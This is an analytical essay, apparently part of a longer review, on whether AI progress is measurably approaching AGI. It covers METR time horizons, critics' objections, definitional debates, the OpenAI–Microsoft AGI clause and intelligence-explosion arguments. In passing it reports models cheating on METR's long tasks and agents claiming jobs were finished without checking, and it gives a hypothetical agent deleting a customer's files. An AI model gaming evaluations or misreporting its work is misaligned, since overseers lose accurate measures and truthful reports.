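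Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR gives no figures for 95% or 99% success, which matter more in practice. Extending Mythos Preview's curve suggests time horizons of about 27 minutes at 95% and three and a half minutes at 99%. These values are rough because METR's evidence is best near the middle of the curve, and the curve may not keep its shape far from there. Small failure rates also add up in long projects. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without an error only 36% of the time.

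METR would presumably reply that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If they do, models will reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length, but later than they reach 50%. The models in the table have 50% horizons between about four and ten times as long as their 80% horizons. At METR's recent doubling time of 129 days, 80% horizons would grow to the length of those 50% horizons in roughly nine to fourteen months.

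### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's main tasks are all software engineering or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI's abilities vary greatly by type of task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways the tasks are easier than real software work: a program can score them all, they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake.

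The set is also running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR called the measurements of the strongest models "extremely noisy". Cheating is another problem. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust.

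*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did less well on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task in a year. The second premise requires this kind of improvement, although here it started from a low level.

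OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed actual research tasks. Between March and October, their completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

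Fitting METR's type of curve to these four percentages gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, because two points per month can't test the shape of the curve, and both 80% values lie well below the range of the data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks and 9 minutes for Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. On real work, models may be learning to succeed sometimes at much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

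### What follows if every ability improves

One defence of the directional argument doesn't depend on any of these measures. Suppose that AGI consists of some list of abilities, and let *M* be any overall measure that rises when one ability improves and the others stay the same. A new system that is better than an old one at everything on the list must score higher on *M*, because changing the old system's scores to the new ones one at a time raises *M* at every step.

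This result is strong because it doesn't depend on agreement about weights. One person may care mostly about mathematics and another about social skill, but both have to accept that the new system is closer to AGI. It doesn't require equal units either, so Lewis's objection doesn't apply. The result also holds if some abilities stay the same, as long as none gets worse. For example, in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven abilities and equalled it on the other three. If an ability did get worse, the weights would matter again, and one reasonable measure could show progress while another showed none.

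The defence fails if one essential ability stays at zero, as memory storage did from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The right measure may then be the geometric mean or the lowest score, and both stay at zero even if the other abilities improve. A defender could answer that better models bring AGI closer in time because they will help researchers solve the memory problem. That may well be true, but the research still has to succeed.

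Even where the defence works, it doesn't show how far away AGI is. The best ECI score rose from 125.8 to 167 in three and a half years, but no point on the scale marks AGI, and Brockman's 70 to 80% requires such a point. At the recent pace, AGI would be less than a year away if it corresponded to a score of 180, but more than eight years away if it corresponded to 300.

Past improvement also does not show that the trend will continue. According to R&D World, Marcus told the Royal Society that scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's Law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that "Moore's Law ran out". The supply of chips and the rising cost of reinforcement learning are reasons to expect a slowdown, while the help AI gives its own developers is a reason to expect faster progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should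 they be?* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

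## The view that current methods will not lead to AGI

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI optimists of a "first step fallacy", the assumption that early success puts a project on the way to its final goal. This is still the most general objection to the directional argument, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pressed it for decades. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares the optimists to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by carrying on. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Stuart's comparison to support her view that researchers wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on a single continuum.

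### What the comparison with the monkey assumes

Climbing even the tallest tree brings a monkey only about 115 metres nearer to the moon, which is about 384,000 kilometres away. Calling this progress seems absurd because trees stop growing and climbing them teaches nobody how to build a rocket. The analogy implies that current AI methods have a ceiling somewhere below AGI, and that improving them contributes little to whatever method will eventually work.

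Neither claim is obvious. Scaling laws include a floor for prediction error, but nobody knows what a model at that floor could do. Language models also help researchers write code and run experiments, including experiments on quite different kinds of AI. François Chollet, however, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, explains that language models drew funding away from other approaches. If Chollet is right, AI became more capable while AGI was delayed. His claim is hard to check because nobody can observe what researchers would have found with the money.

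Mitchell's examples are mixed evidence for this view. Commentators described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps toward more general AI. Deep Blue was not such a step, since its methods were of little use outside games, but GPT-3 is a direct predecessor of models that now do a much wider range of work. Mitchell left open whether larger networks and more data could produce understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing", which was a reasonable position in 2021.

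Dreyfus goes further and says there is no reason to think AI is possible, in which case talk of incremental progress toward it makes no sense. But if AGI is a list of things that people can do, progress toward it is meaningful even if no known method can achieve everything on the list. His more modest point, that limited early success is a poor basis for predicting final success, is much stronger.

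In the independently published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that scale has a ceiling because it lets a model cover more tasks but leaves the model's structure fixed. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would solve the problem better. This is true of the model alone, but an agent can write a decision tree, fit it to the data and use the result. People also learn new jobs without growing new brain regions. To establish a ceiling, a critic has to identify an ability that AGI needs and explain why current methods can't supply it.

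### Learning that lasts

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters when training ends. Anything a user tells the model afterwards goes into its context window, the text it can consider at one time. Yann LeCun's objections in March 2026 included this lack of lasting memory, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, which a person could read in 50 hours, so it has plenty of room for one project but very little for a career.

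Developers could keep adjusting a model's parameters after release. But the same parameters support many abilities, so training that reduces the error on new material can increase it on old material. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can limit it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but each update then has to repeat some earlier training.

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is the clearest evidence of the gap, though the model dates from 2025. Defenders of current methods reply that a system can keep notes and search them later, and that companies release retrained models every few months. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of pie charts, but much less well for skills, because the model has to work from the description each time instead of getting better at the task. Retraining can improve skills, but it happens on the developer's schedule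 and usually leaves out what a particular office learned recently.

### Learning from few examples

Joscha Bach described to Musser a standard of learning better than people do from less reading. No human could meet it, so it is an ideal rather than a condition for AGI. A more modest version of the objection is that AGI should learn about as efficiently as people do.

Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports LeCun's estimate that a typical large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. He also says that a four-year-old has received more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model ever trained. If children learn from less data than models do, models need a better way of learning, but if children receive more, models may just need a different kind of data.

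By a rough calculation, a four-year-old has received about as much visual data as there is text in a language model's training set of 30 trillion tokens. The child has been awake for around 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes, while the tokens, at four bytes each, come to 120 trillion. But children born blind receive far less data and still develop general intelligence, so the quantity of sensory data can't be the whole explanation.

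One reply is that children don't start from nothing. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience", so perhaps a model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution can't have passed on that much detailed knowledge, though it may have passed on a very good method of learning, which critics say AI lacks.

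Defenders can also answer that how much training a model needs hardly matters, because a developer trains it once and can then copy it, and that in-context learning needs only a few examples. Both points are strong where data are plentiful, but they help less with a rare disease or a new company's procedures. Text is also finite. Xataka cites an Epoch AI estimate that the internet has about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, only ten times LeCun's figure. Reinforcement learning gets around this limit in fields such as mathematics, where models can generate their own practice and a program can check it.

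### Models of the physical world

LeCun mainly proposes training systems on video and other sensor data instead of mostly on text. No system can predict every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable. His V-JEPA design therefore turns each scene into a list of numbers that leaves out most unpredictable detail, and learns to predict the next list. If the model also takes an action as input, a robot can use it to compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the best one. For example, the robot could predict that a cup will fall if pushed past the edge of a table, without pushing it.

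A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, also questions whether text is enough, arguing that it omits the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers have (AAAI 2025). The panel adds that passive learners typically pick up correlations, while a system that acts can test what causes what. This point about passive learning also counts against learning from video alone. But an agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is acting and seeing the consequences, which may help explain why AI has been so strong at software. The panel says a body is sufficient for learning about causes this way but "not strictly necessary".

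Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill, so under those definitions poor physical understanding rules out AGI only if abstract thought depends on physical understanding. LeCun believes it does, but he hasn't yet shown this with a system that reasons better than language models because it learned from the physical world. When his company announced its funding in March, it had set no date for its first world model.

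Yann LeCun's wording changed during 2026. In January he called language models a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong* (2026). In March he said they would become even more useful for writing code but would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". By June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he accepted that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". If they are only slow, his disagreement with OpenAI is about timing rather than whether the method can work. In July he was calling them a dead end again, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun has a financial interest in this view, since his company raised $1.03 billion on the premise that its rivals have chosen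 the wrong method.

### Reasoning in unfamiliar cases

At a conference in Malmö in September 2026, LeCun defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026) reports that he cited the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that people show intelligence when they lack knowledge and have to act anyway. Gary Marcus has similarly argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on cases unlike those in their training.

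Mitchell attributes such failures to shortcut learning, in which a network finds a pattern that gives correct answers in training for the wrong reason. Suppose a small network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. It can reduce its training error to zero by always writing 0 at the end, but it will then copy 1011 as 1010. Training on more data removes a shortcut if the data includes exceptions to it, which is why scale helps, but the model may have other shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

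Marcus's examples in an October 2025 talk included image models that draw five hands when asked for three and wiring diagrams that could kill somebody. Models have since produced major mathematical results, including solutions to previously unsolved problems, which are unfamiliar by any ordinary standard. This is good evidence against LeCun's claim, in the interview that Xataka describes, that models only retrieve stored answers. It isn't evidence against the narrower claim that they are unreliable, because in mathematics a model can make many attempts and discard the failures, but an agent that has deleted a customer's files can't discard that mistake. The 80% time horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks have grown slowly, which suggests that reliability still lags behind capability.

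### The 2025 survey of researchers

Many researchers shared these doubts before the models of 2026 appeared. AAAI surveyed its community for the panel's report, which came out in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

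The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller, self-selected group. AAAI's members also include many specialists in symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

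The question was whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2030 after one new idea could have answered "very unlikely". The survey also predates even GPT-5, so it may not reflect the respondents' current views.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has publicly praised Marcus for his warnings about language models. R&D World presents this as a reversal, because Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods able to use more compute eventually outperform others. The two views are compatible, since one can favour such methods and still think that predicting human text is the wrong use of compute.

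### The sceptics' record

Critics of AI have made some bad predictions. An early one appears in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a hostile MIT memo. The table lists this prediction with five others, most of them about a particular machine, model or date.

| Date | Critic | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Hubert Dreyfus | A computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong | Overturned. Robots played it in the 1980s, and one from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people in 2024 |
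| 1984 | Drew McDermott | AI funding might collapse in about five years | Held. A slump known as an "AI winter" began in the late 1980s |
| January 2022 | LeCun | No model could learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Overturned. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 |
| March 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning alone was hitting a wall | Disputed. Models improved greatly, but with added tools and programs |
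| Before August 2025 | Marcus | GPT-5 would disappoint | Largely held at its launch, but later models improved quickly |
| June 2026 | LeCun | There will be no "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027 | Open |

These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so counting how many predictions came true would prove little. In the clear failures, Dreyfus and LeCun each named a single task that they said the method couldn't do, and later programs or larger models did it. Dreyfus's broader doubts about programs built from hand-written rules held up better. As Mitchell recounts, the expert systems of the 1980s (programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules) broke down in new situations because they lacked common sense. Dreyfus was right about that method, but this is weak evidence about neural networks, which learn from examples.

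In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reviews his 2023 forecasts, which included price wars, scarce profits and no lasting lead for OpenAI, and finds that they have held up well. They are mostly about business, though, and a company can lose money even if its AI system is very capable.

The optimists' record is no better. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, who said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Elon Musk, who promised in 2019 that there would be more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Shane Legg predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In November 2026 he was still giving odds on the arrival of AGI, so by his own reckoning it had not yet arrived.

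### Moving the goalposts

Musser writes that the field used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after every advance, including the victories at chess and Go. Defenders of current methods complain that critics redefine it whenever a machine passes their test, so no result can count against the critics' view.

The critics answer that the early tests were poor proxies for general intelligence, so replacing them was a correction. Deep Blue won at chess largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Chess had seemed a reasonable test because people who play it very well usually think well in other ways too. Mitchell adds that researchers often name a benchmark after the ability they hope it measures. Machines beat the human scores on tests of "reading comprehension" partly by exploiting statistical shortcuts, without being able to read as people do.

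This answer is fair for any one test but less convincing after a long series of tests. A critic can avoid the problem by naming tasks in advance and accepting the result, as Marcus has done in a bet with Miles Brundage. Optimists also change their standards, but to make them easier to meet, as Jensen Huang did with his billion-dollar app.

### Which methods count as current

Marcus now says that companies have quietly taken his advice. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports his claim, from an interview published on 7 November, that they have been wrapping their models in conventional programs since late 2023. He calls the combination neurosymbolic AI and says that nobody wants to admit to it. As evidence, the article describes code that Anthropic accidentally published in March for its programming assistant, Claude Code. A university study estimated that 98.4% of the more than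 500,000 lines were infrastructure around the basic agent loop.

Lines of code are a poor measure of which part of a system like Claude Code does the reasoning, because they don't include the trained model. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, points out that the old expert systems kept a specialist's knowledge in their rules, while today the model supplies the knowledge and the harness contains no knowledge of the subject. By line count, Claude Code is far more than half symbolic, so it would easily meet the standard that most of AAAI's respondents set for human-level reasoning, but this reflects the vagueness of the percentage more than Claude Code's abilities.

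The columnist supports Marcus on one point by crediting rules outside the model with correcting some kinds of faults. Until 2025, he says, a model left to run in a loop for ten steps would drift off task, lose track of the middle of a long job or report it finished without checking. Running an old model in a new harness and a new model in an old one would better test which change matters more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still defends his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than compute, data and the length of training. Chollet draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his puzzles in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough but said that more compute alone would not have got the same results from GPT-4.

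The predictions of Amodei, Marcus and LeCun conflict only if they say beforehand which additions to current methods would count as a new method. Suppose that in 2028 a system matches people on all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and that it consists of a language model, a harness and a new component that safely updates the model's parameters every night. Amodei could credit compute and data, Marcus could call the system a hybrid, and LeCun could say that the new component was the change of paradigm he had asked for.

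## The view that AGI is too ill-defined to be a goal or a measure

Some critics think AGI is a badly defined goal, so they don't ask which methods will lead to it. They argue that people are a poor model of general intelligence, that the term distorts research, or that there is no level of ability at which AI's effects on the world would change abruptly.

### Human intelligence as a special case

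Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is itself specialised. If so, matching it can't make a machine general. Evolution prepared people to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard, although chess proved much easier for computers. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only compared with other people, because programs that play far better are not particularly difficult to write.

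Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis holds that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

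People can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but most of the others aren't worth solving. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts. There are about a trillion combinations, and nearly all such rules have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising a trillion answers, which nobody can do or needs to do. Echolocation is a better example of a human limitation, because it is useful to the animals that have it. Even so, "general" doesn't normally mean "universal". A general hospital is more general than an eye clinic even though it can't treat every disease.

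Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. They conclude that definitions covering every computable task, such as Legg and Hutter's, are not feasible. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This argument would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but learning to read helps with thousands of them.

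They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Their definition has some of the faults they find in others, since it still refers to everything humans can do, and they leave "utility" undefined. Calculating an average learning speed also requires a list of tasks.

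### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the need for such a list into a formal claim. The statement "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the possible tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and how much compute, time and other resources the system may use. Majumdar then sets nine conditions for AGI, including learning, robustness and knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong. The condition for breadth is

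probability(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random from the chosen mix. Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail.

The main claim is hard to dispute, but its proof shows very little. The proof compares a world containing only a task the system does well with a world containing only a task it does badly. The verdict obviously differs between the two, but it might not differ between two mixes of tasks that anyone would seriously propose.

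Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being AGI. This is true only of systems right at the borderline, as it would be for any exam with a pass mark. Suppose the definition allows a 10% failure rate. A system that fails 4% of tasks remains AGI until tasks it fails replace more than 6.25% of the mix. For a system that fails 9.9%, a change of about 0.11% is enough. A related proof, about robustness to changes in the tasks themselves, works only if the definition allows no failures.

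Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no program, including the AI system itself, can reliably certify AGI. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem concerns unrestricted programs, some of which run forever. Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, so an examiner can run one on a task and wait for it to finish, and Majumdar doesn't show that the theorem still applies. Practical testing also doesn't need certainty. A system that fails at least 1% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row.

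Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors". This criticism is fair when a forecaster gives a date without defining AGI, but one who specifies the tasks an AI must do and the score it must reach is making a meaningful prediction.

### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more practical complaint in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which researchers assume they share a goal because they use the same term. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for by relying on the promise that it will be general. A hospital that buys a general assistant, for instance, still has to decide whether to use it for drafting letters or suggesting diagnoses, and how many errors are acceptable in each.

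The other traps concern how researchers choose goals and test claims. A vague goal encourages bad science because no experiment can test an imprecise claim. Treating AGI as purely technical hides choices about whose needs count. Goals may also win support through funding and luck instead of merit, and people outside the field may have no say in them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Goldfeder and colleagues partly disagree, because they want to keep a single guiding goal but replace AGI with a better one.

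How much harm the term does is hard to test, because nobody can observe the same field without it. The pursuit of AGI has also produced precise work, such as Chollet's puzzles and DeepMind's ten faculties. Medical researchers manage without an exact definition of health, because each trial has a specific outcome to measure. The complaint is therefore strongest when a company or laboratory uses "AGI" in place of a specific goal, and weaker when the word only loosely names the field's ambition.

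### Capability without a break in effects

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI capability will bring sudden economic or social effects, because useful effects depend on adoption, which is slow. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test was unmistakable and whose consequences were immediate. When they wrote, some commentators were already calling OpenAI's o3 AGI, but the economy had changed little.

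They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it is in a position to change. A brilliant system can't move a bank's money without access to its accounts, while a mediocre one with access can do a great deal of damage. Institutions decide much of what a system is in a position to change, so a capability score alone is a poor guide to benefits or risks.

This argument would apply even if AGI were precisely defined, because a precise threshold could also pass without any visible break, as a person's fortieth birthday does. In September 2026, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and the economy showed no obvious break. That doesn't settle the matter, because anyone who thinks Astra isn't AGI can say the real test is still to come.

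A more serious objection is that the last step of automation may matter far more than the earlier ones. Suppose a project has ten steps that take equally long, and AI does nine of them instantly. A person still has to do the tenth, so the project can go at most ten times faster. Automating the tenth step removes that limit. So the effects of AI could rise very steeply as some kind of work nears full automation, although the point where this happens need not match any definition of AGI.

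### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made large sums of money depend on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The contract became public in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that it defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. Huxiu objects that the contract never made clear what AGI was. The objection is fair, because the definition doesn't specify which work counts or how to measure it.

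The definition also did not say who would decide whether it had been met. OpenAI's website, as quoted by Fortune (2024), gave that decision to OpenAI's board, so OpenAI controlled the condition that would end Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a report in The Information that AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the charter's definition. The companies' public statements from 2025 and 2026 don't mention the figure, so the evidence for it is The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave investors.

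The test made sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until the technology could repay them in full. It was a strange test of intelligence, though, because the same system might pass while OpenAI had no serious competitors and fail after a price war.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not specify the panel's members, criteria or definition of AGI. The article adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claiming such a milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

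Microsoft (2026) said in a joint statement on 27 February that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not give the definition. The companies amended the agreement two months later. The table compares the terms OpenAI announced in October with those Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
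| Microsoft's licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Where customers can get OpenAI's models through an API (a connection for other software) | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

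The April statement never mentions AGI. It says the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from this that the AGI clause is gone, and Brockman confirmed it in September.

Many contracts contain vague words, such as "reasonable", which courts can interpret by looking at earlier cases. There were no earlier cases on the meaning of "AGI", and each company had a large financial interest in whether it had been achieved. The companies' experience is good evidence that AGI is a poor trigger for payments, but much weaker evidence against using the term to compare systems, which doesn't require anyone to decide exactly when AGI arrived.

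### Vague terms and comparison

"Adult" is also a vague word, apart from its legal meaning. Nobody can say exactly when a person becomes an adult, but a forty-year-old clearly is one and a four-year-old clearly isn't. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, while a system that learned any job as quickly as a person and did it as well as the best specialist would count as AGI under almost any definition.

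"Healthy" is a closer comparison because it combines many different things. Doctors measure blood pressure, eyesight and so on separately, and researchers can do the same for AI with defined levels or profiles of abilities. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had five levels for tracking its progress, none of them labelled AGI. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as writing in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

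Levels and profiles still require a choice of what to measure, and more careful grading can't resolve disagreement about that choice. People broadly agree on what matters for health, but most definitions of AGI measure skill, which Chollet thinks is the wrong thing to measure.

Majumdar's framework suggests a way to compare systems despite this, because it allows a claim to cover a range of task mixes. One system is then closer to AGI than another if it is ahead under every reasonable definition. Suppose system A passes 60% of office tasks and 40% of scientific ones, while system B passes 90% and 30%. B has the higher average whenever office tasks carry more than a quarter of the weight. People who would give office tasks anything from 40% to 80% of the weight can therefore agree that B is closer without settling on an exact figure. Someone who would give them only 10% would rank A higher,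 because they disagree about what AGI is for rather than how to interpret the scores.

One system can be closer to AGI than another even though AGI has no sharp boundary. The Alps have no exact edge either, but a driver who has gone from Hamburg to Munich is closer to them. GPT-5 was closer to AGI than GPT-4 by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since it did better on most of the ten abilities and worse on none. Whether it was also closer by Chollet's definition depends on how efficiently each model learns, which those scores don't measure.

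Mark Chen's claim to be 80% of the way to AGI needs an endpoint as well as a direction. For the drive to the Alps, the choice of endpoint hardly matters, because the places where the Alps could be said to begin are close together compared with the length of the trip. But the possible endpoints for AGI are decades apart in the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, so Chen's figure means little until he says which definition he is using.

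## The view that the singularity is a threshold

People who expect an intelligence explosion don't need a full definition of AGI, because they care mainly about whether AI can do the research that improves AI. They think the course of technology will change once it can.

### Good's argument

Good reached the intelligence explosion in four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
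2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, until they left human intelligence far behind.

The design claim follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It is less clear why the process would repeat, because a machine could design better than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a partial answer in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the machine, then the machine, as a better designer, should be able to improve on any machine people can make, including itself. This is a reason to expect one more step, but not to expect later steps to be as large.

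### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers splits Good's argument into three claims, each about a different level of intelligence.

| Level | Meaning | Why Chalmers expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | Engineers can usually improve a method such as machine learning once it works |
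| AI++, or superintelligence | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse | Each AI+ system can design a better one |

Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. The step from AI to AI+ also depends on whether the method of creating AI can be refined. Biological reproduction, for example, produces human-level minds, but parents can't refine it to produce geniuses.

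The step to superintelligence relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that this may fail. Good's reasoning can't rule out that the gains shrink with each generation. If one generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

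Chalmers also describes a slower process than the word "explosion" suggests. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks years would be a reasonable guess.

### Where the threshold lies

Good's threshold is a machine that beats people at everything, although skill at AI research alone might be enough. Recent work puts the threshold at the point where AI research can sustain its own acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but thinks it is still useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun.

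### The condition for acceleration

Most of this work uses a formula that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of AI software, for instance how much useful work it does per unit of compute.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to more effort. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
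- β (beta) is how quickly new improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.
- c is a constant.

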